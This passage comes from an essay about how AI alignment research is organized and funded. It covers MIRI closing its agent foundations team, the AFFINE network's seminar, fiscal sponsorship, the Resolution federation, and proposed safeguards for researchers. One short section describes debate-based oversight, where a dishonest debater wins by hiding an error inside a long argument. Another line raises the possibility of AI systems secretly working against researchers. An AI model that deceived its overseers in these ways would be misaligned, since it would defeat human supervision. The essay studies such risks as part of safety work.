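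Staff with so few outside options have another reason to keep quiet about their doubts, since they could lose the only job in their subject if they disagree with the institute. Savings, published work and skills that other employers recognize make it easier for researchers to leave and also make them better critics of their own institute.

### What an institute owes the people it stops paying

There is a strong argument that MIRI had the right to stop funding agent foundations. A charity holds its donors' money for a purpose, and MIRI's purpose was never to employ logicians. Once its leaders believed that agent foundations would not help in time, continuing to fund it out of loyalty would have left less money for work they thought might prevent a catastrophe. Few donors would want a charity to follow a plan its own leaders had stopped believing in. Kitcher's case for a stubborn minority doesn't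 refute this argument, because he didn't claim that any particular organization had to fund one.

But the researchers had also taken a risk for MIRI. They had spent years acquiring knowledge that hardly any other employer wanted, partly because MIRI asked them to. An institute that benefits from this kind of commitment should pay some of the cost of the researchers' transition when it ends the arrangement. Doing so is also in its interest, since talented people will be less willing to join an unusual agenda if they expect to be out of work at the next change of strategy.

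Supporting researchers after a change of direction need not cost much. If MIRI's team had five people who each cost $200,000 a year (both figures are invented), another year of support would have cost $1 million, about 15% of what MIRI planned to spend in 2025 and about 6% of the reserves it expected to have at the end of 2024. MIRI's announcement didn't mention severance pay or transitional grants, though MIRI may have provided them privately. Demski's account suggests that he still had to look for money almost immediately, whatever he received.

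A departing team needs time as well as money. Demski lost half a year of research before the closure, while he was taking part in the decision. Consulting the people affected was better than surprising them, but a long consultation with an uncertain result can use up the time they need to prepare to leave. A director could avoid some of this by setting a date for the decision and promising a fixed period of pay after it, whatever the outcome.

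Donors could also protect a team in advance with restricted gifts. If most of the team's money had been restricted to agent foundations, the researchers might have been able to take what remained to another charity. But restricted money could keep people working on an agenda after they had good reason to abandon it. Donors could reduce that risk by funding three years of research and a fourth year for the researchers to finish, publish and find other work, with the fourth year's money available even if they concluded that the agenda had failed.

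## Other ways to house the same research

MIRI's leaders could end the agent foundations team with one decision because they controlled its salaries, its legal home and its access to donors. Other arrangements divide those powers among more people. Researchers can raise money individually through a network, run an independent group inside somebody else's charity, or join a federation of teams. These arrangements differ in who can end the work, who is well placed to criticize it, and what the researchers keep if it ends.

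### A network that raises money for individuals

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) began as an attempt to raise money for some of MIRI's former theorists. One of the people behind it expected the theorists to keep applying for grants separately, and would have welcomed a more structured organization in AFFINE's place.

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design, a total of $244,000, or about 0.7% of the money in the round. It also recommended $593,000 for the research program of Sam Eisenstat, who has a strong record. This was more than twice what it recommended for AFFINE, a network set up to help people like him.

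A network has no director who can end everyone's work at once. It is better than a single employer at keeping somebody working on the agenda, but worse at keeping a particular group together. Suppose five researchers hold separate one-year grants, each with an independent 80% chance of renewal. The chance that all five lose their funding is one in 3,125, but the chance that all five keep it is only 33%. If they instead shared an employer with an 80% chance of renewing its own grant, all five would keep their jobs 80% of the time and lose them the other 20%. On average, four people keep their jobs either way.

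Because the field is small, an institute's leaders may still help decide whether researchers who leave it get their next grant. MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were two of the six evaluators on the 2025 round's main track, and outsiders can't tell how they rated their former colleagues' applications or whether they recused themselves. The fund's method limits this problem because it favors applications that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone finds acceptable.

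By 2026 AFFINE was concentrating on newcomers. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed to gather about 35 technically skilled people, who needed no background in AI safety, at a chateau in the Czech countryside. After a month, the organizers would choose about ten of them for a further 11 months of paid study and research. They published an estimate of how much of the plan's full value each level of funding would buy:

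| Money raised | What it would pay for | Share of the full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Preparation while larger funders made up their minds | 6% |
| $180,000 | The one-month seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and the full fellowship | 100% |

On these figures, the $60,000 that adds a minimal fellowship buys almost as much as the next $1.4 million. When a commenter questioned this, an organizer who goes by plex admitted that the estimate for the cheap version was probably too high. That version would put three to seven fellows in a hotel for AI safety researchers on very small stipends, and would probably miss many of the best applicants.

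By February 2026, a private funder had agreed to pay for the seminar, but AFFINE was still looking for money for the other 11 months. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had advised donors to pay for both. He thought learning to approach the alignment problem probably took several years, and without longer support much of what people learned in a month might be wasted.

The seminar was due to run from April 28 to May 28. According to AFFINE, 30 people took part, and the organizers credited 19 mentors, including Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. Participants tutored one another using an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain.

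The organizers found it hard to persuade participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced. Halfway through the seminar, they called a compulsory meeting to tell everyone to stop concentrating on presentable results. They later concluded that the schedule had been too tight and that people had learned most while standing around a whiteboard. They had also come to value the participants who worked on policy and communication, though they had first thought it was a mistake to select them.

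A month after the seminar, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They were still in touch with about seven others on average. The organizers rightly didn't take these numbers very seriously. People who spend a month in a chateau with friendly, clever company will usually rate it highly, whether or not it made them better researchers. AFFINE had said in advance that it didn't expect promising research within the program, so the lack of a discovery isn't evidence of failure either.

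AFFINE received useful criticism before the seminar because it raised money in public. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, thought the plan didn't explain what makes someone good at it. He wrote that people often escape into studying linear algebra because the path is clear, while the real problem has no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the program, answered that knowing the existing work helps people see which ideas fail and why, and that the research skills Mayer described would come mostly in the 11 months after the seminar. His answer was reasonable, but it depended on those 11 months, which had no funding.

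Richard Ngo, another commenter, worried that selecting for "decent team players" could exclude some of the best scientists. Linda Linsefors, who had helped run AI Safety Camp, endorsed the project but then noticed that the written plan was quite different from the one she had discussed with plex. All three critics later served as mentors. None of them depended on AFFINE for a salary, so they could object freely. However, almost everyone in the discussion already agreed that the field neglects this kind of theory.

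If a network closes, its members keep their own grants, publications and reputations, but perhaps little else. After the seminar, AFFINE's three core organizers asked donors for two months' pay at minimum wage so that they could plan a second seminar for January. They still hoped to start a longer fellowship and eventually a hub for several research organizations. The members of MIRI's former team who reunited did so at Resolution, and AFFINE never became a lasting home for the team.

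### An independent group inside another charity

AI Impacts had more stability than a loose network without becoming a separate charity. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. MIRI was its fiscal sponsor, but AI Impacts raised its own money. By July 2022 it had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

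Around 2023, AI Impacts asked donors to give to MIRI, which automatically marked online gifts as meant for AI Impacts. People who sent a check had to write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line. Otherwise, MIRI wouldn't have known where to direct the money, and it could easily have ended up in MIRI's general funds.

If MIRI's leaders had lost interest in forecasting, AI Impacts could still have paid its staff from its own donations. It would have needed a new legal home only if MIRI had stopped acting as its sponsor. Its funders had more power over it than MIRI did. Even with a well-known sponsor, AI Impacts told donors that it wasn't fully funded through 2023.

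A sponsor's indifference to a group's research is useful when the research is unpopular, but an indifferent sponsor also has little reason to notice if the work is bad, so outside donors have to judge its quality. AI Impacts was easier for them to judge than an agent foundations team would be, because an educated reader can follow much of a report about the future of AI.

Donations to a sponsored group legally belong to the charity that received them, so what the group keeps if it leaves depends on its agreement with that sponsor. Under a good agreement, the group can take its name, records and unspent donations to another charity. A group that has never discussed this may learn only when it tries to leave that it has no right to any of them.

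MIRI rejected sponsorship for its agent foundations team, but it seems to have accepted something similar for one member. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split Eisenstat's 2025 grant equally between MIRI and Ashgro, and MIRI's website still listed him under research in 2026. MIRI's leaders could therefore receive money for a named theorist without paying for his work from general funds or asking the rest of the organization to support it. They were evidently willing to host some agent foundations research, though they might have objected to the extra work of sponsoring a whole team.

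A specialist sponsor may be a safer host than a research institute, because a charity whose business is hosting other people's projects is less likely to drop one when its leaders change their views about AI. But Ashgro, one such sponsor, appears in eight entries in the 2025 round, including both of AFFINE's. If it got into legal or financial trouble, it could disrupt several small agendas at once.

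### A federation of research teams

Timaeus was a dedicated institute much like ARC's theory team. It credited its agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on singular learning theory. This branch of mathematics studies learning systems, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. It uses the geometry of those settings to predict which solutions training will favor and how well they will work on new data.

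Timaeus had found a subject with some wider appeal, but its funding was still modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for it in 2025, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge. Timaeus could claim 75 cents for every dollar it raised elsewhere by September 30, 2026, so it needed about $275,000 from other donors to get the full amount.

*Sequent*, by Geoffrey Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced a new nonprofit of the same name on June 10, 2026. Its founders came from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving was chief scientist. That team had run a £30 million program of alignment research grants. Two weeks after the announcement, the founders renamed the nonprofit Resolution because, Irving explained, a friend had just launched a software verification company called Sequent.

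Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, funded by a grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant provides $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The full $160 million is more than four times the total of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after first talking with Irving and his colleagues.

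At Resolution, a handful of research directors will report to Irving, and each will control the direction, culture and hiring of one area. Resolution wants to keep the qualities that make small alignment teams succeed, such as opinionated leaders and little time spent on coordination. Its founders don't think any one of their approaches is highly likely to work, so they want to try several at once.

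#### The case for sharing ideas

The founders favor one large organization mainly because a partial success in one subject might fill a gap in another. Developers might learn from singular learning theory when during training an intervention would affect a model most, but not what behavior to encourage. They might learn that from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided.

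Debate, a form of scalable oversight, is another example. Two AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge picks the winner. Game theorists may be able to prove that honest play is the best strategy for both systems, but the proof is of little use if training never leads the systems to that strategy. Someone who studies learning would have to find out whether it does.

Irving told 80,000 Hours about a case from his time at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who later led METR, ran debates between people about physics problems that the judge hadn't seen. Each time she found a way for the dishonest side to win, she changed the rules, but she eventually found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that the honest debater couldn't find, then point out that nobody had shown what was wrong. Theorists can describe this problem precisely, but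 they still have no good solution.

Barnes's experiments are a good example of practical work giving theorists a problem they might not have thought of. They took place inside an AI company, so this doesn't require a federation. The founders cite their own collaboration between Timaeus and the UK institute as a reason to merge, but they worked together successfully with different employers, which weakens the case for sharing one.

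Their stronger argument is about speed, because they think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If it took three years, two groups that exchanged ideas every six months would have six opportunities to learn from each other, while colleagues who talked every week would have about 150. Most of those conversations would produce nothing, but a short deadline favors people who can get an answer the same afternoon. Over 20 years, the difference matters much less, and separate groups might develop more original ideas if left alone for a while.

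A federation may also improve criticism by supplying the rival teams that ARC lacks. At Resolution, a learning theorist can understand much of an agent foundations paper without having a stake in whether it is right. Whether people use this advantage will depend on how well they get along and how the directors divide the budget. Jeremy Gillen's team joined with doubts about automating alignment research, and Gillen says Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions on this. If those discussions include real disagreement, they will be better evidence of openness than any statement about its culture.

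#### The case for sharing costs

The need for computing and security is a more straightforward reason to combine. The founders expect AI companies to keep some of their best models private for long periods and share them only with organizations that can protect them from theft. A team of five can't easily afford a security department. Resolution can spread the cost over several teams and use the same engineers to build research tools for all of them.

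This helps only if AI systems become useful for the research in question. Resolution's founders admit that automation may not work in time, even if the AI systems aren't secretly working against them, because mistakes in research judgment can be very hard to catch. Theory may make some mistakes easier to find, since a failed proof can rule out an idea before anyone runs an experiment. That test is less useful to Gillen's team when it is still deciding what its definitions should be.

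Joining an AI company would have given the founders plenty of computing power and access to models. They decided against it partly so that they could speak out loudly if they found only obstacles to alignment. They also thought that safety research at the companies had narrowed to a few approaches, most of them experimental, and that a researcher promised independence there would still feel drawn toward urgent work.

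#### The risks its founders admit

The founders accept that the same pull toward uniformity could affect Resolution, and they plan to resist it by building variety into the culture from the start and supporting independent organizations. The plan is sensible, but it would not stop Irving from closing an unpopular area. A director's freedom to hire is also limited, since Resolution has already withdrawn an agent foundations offer over the candidate's public opinions.

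Resolution may also weaken other organizations in the field by hiring their researchers. Its founders say that experienced people capable of starting new teams are already scarce, and that Resolution may make the shortage worse. Part of its $52 million grant depends on successful hiring, which could give it a reason to recruit a good researcher even when the field would gain more if that person stayed at a small institute.

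Resolution launched with no plans to hire people who still needed a lot of mentoring. Its founders worried that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers and deprive the field of new ideas. Gillen's team has since said it will take interns and junior researchers later, so a director may be able to correct part of the problem. AFFINE tries to train such people, but it relies on some of the same experts. Demski and Kaarel Hänni both mentored at its seminar and are now on Gillen's team.

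Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, but its $108 million grant should protect the staff for some time. If 60 employees cost $300,000 each per year (an invented figure), salaries would total $18 million a year and the grant would last six years, excluding spending on computers. Several agendas would then run out of money at the same time. Separate institutes wouldn't completely remove this risk, since AFFINE, Eisenstat, MIRI and Timaeus all applied to the same fund in 2025. Resolution hopes to raise more from other sources once it can show results.

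Resolution will probably be good for its staff while it has money and Irving's support. People who lose their project may be able to join another area, which is an advantage over a small institute. Resolution's default is also to publish quickly and openly, after checking whether the results could be misused, so departing researchers should have more published work to show than MIRI's software team did. The organization was only four months old in early October 2026, so it was too early to know whether its teams would stay independent when they compete for money.

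ARC is growing separately under Christiano. Resolution wants to discuss heuristic arguments, among other subjects, internally or with other groups, and hopes to share some of its automation tools. ARC might therefore get some of the benefits without giving up control of its agenda. Its theorists would also have another possible employer if either organization changed direction. For such a small subject, keeping the two organizations separate is worth some duplicated office costs.

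### Safeguards that any institute could adopt

Severance reserves are still only a proposal, as far as is publicly known. An institute would set aside several months' pay for each researcher, to be paid out if its leaders end the research. Six months' pay for Resolution's imagined 60 employees would cost $9 million, about 8% of the guaranteed part of its grant. The promise should be in employment contracts, because a board that only sets money aside can later vote to spend it on something else.

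A network can't save much when its organizers are asking for minimum wage. A funder could instead add the reserve to each grant. For example, it might award $200,000 for one year and promise another $50,000 if it decided not to renew. The researcher would have three months to finish a paper and look for work, and the funder could stop supporting a weak project without suddenly cutting off someone's pay.

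Donors have partly tried transferable restricted grants. AI Impacts received earmarked gifts through MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that a program's sponsor may change after the fund publishes a recommendation. Eisenstat's grant went further by using two charities at once. These examples show that donors can support a program without tying it permanently to one host, but not that a researcher can take unspent money elsewhere after a disagreement.

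A grant agreement could settle that in advance. If the host stopped the research, it would have to transfer the remaining money, within perhaps 90 days, to another charity that agreed to continue the work. The donor would have to approve the new host and would get the money back if no suitable one came forward. Such a clause would be harder to apply at Resolution, where several teams will share engineers and computers, unless each team has its own budget from the start.

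Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is a partial precedent for external reviews, but MIRI hadn't agreed in advance to change its plans if the result was bad. Some recent funding has deadlines or conditions, but an organization could meet them without proving any useful theorems. Timaeus's matching pledge depended on other donors contributing by a certain date, and Resolution's extra $52 million depends on staff and computing needs.

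A scheduled review that could change an institute's research plans is still only a proposal. The institute's leaders would announce the date, the question and the reviewers at least a year ahead, then publish the reviewers' report with their own reply. At least one reviewer should understand the agenda in detail, and at least one should be a good mathematician or machine learning researcher who doubts that the agenda matters. The institute or its donors would need to pay the reviewers for weeks of reading.

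AFFINE could use a simpler version. Two years after the seminar, an outsider could find out how many of the thirty participants still work on alignment theory, and ask someone who wasn't a mentor to read the best thing each of them has written. Comparing the participants with applicants AFFINE narrowly rejected would help separate the effect of the seminar from the talent of the people it chose.
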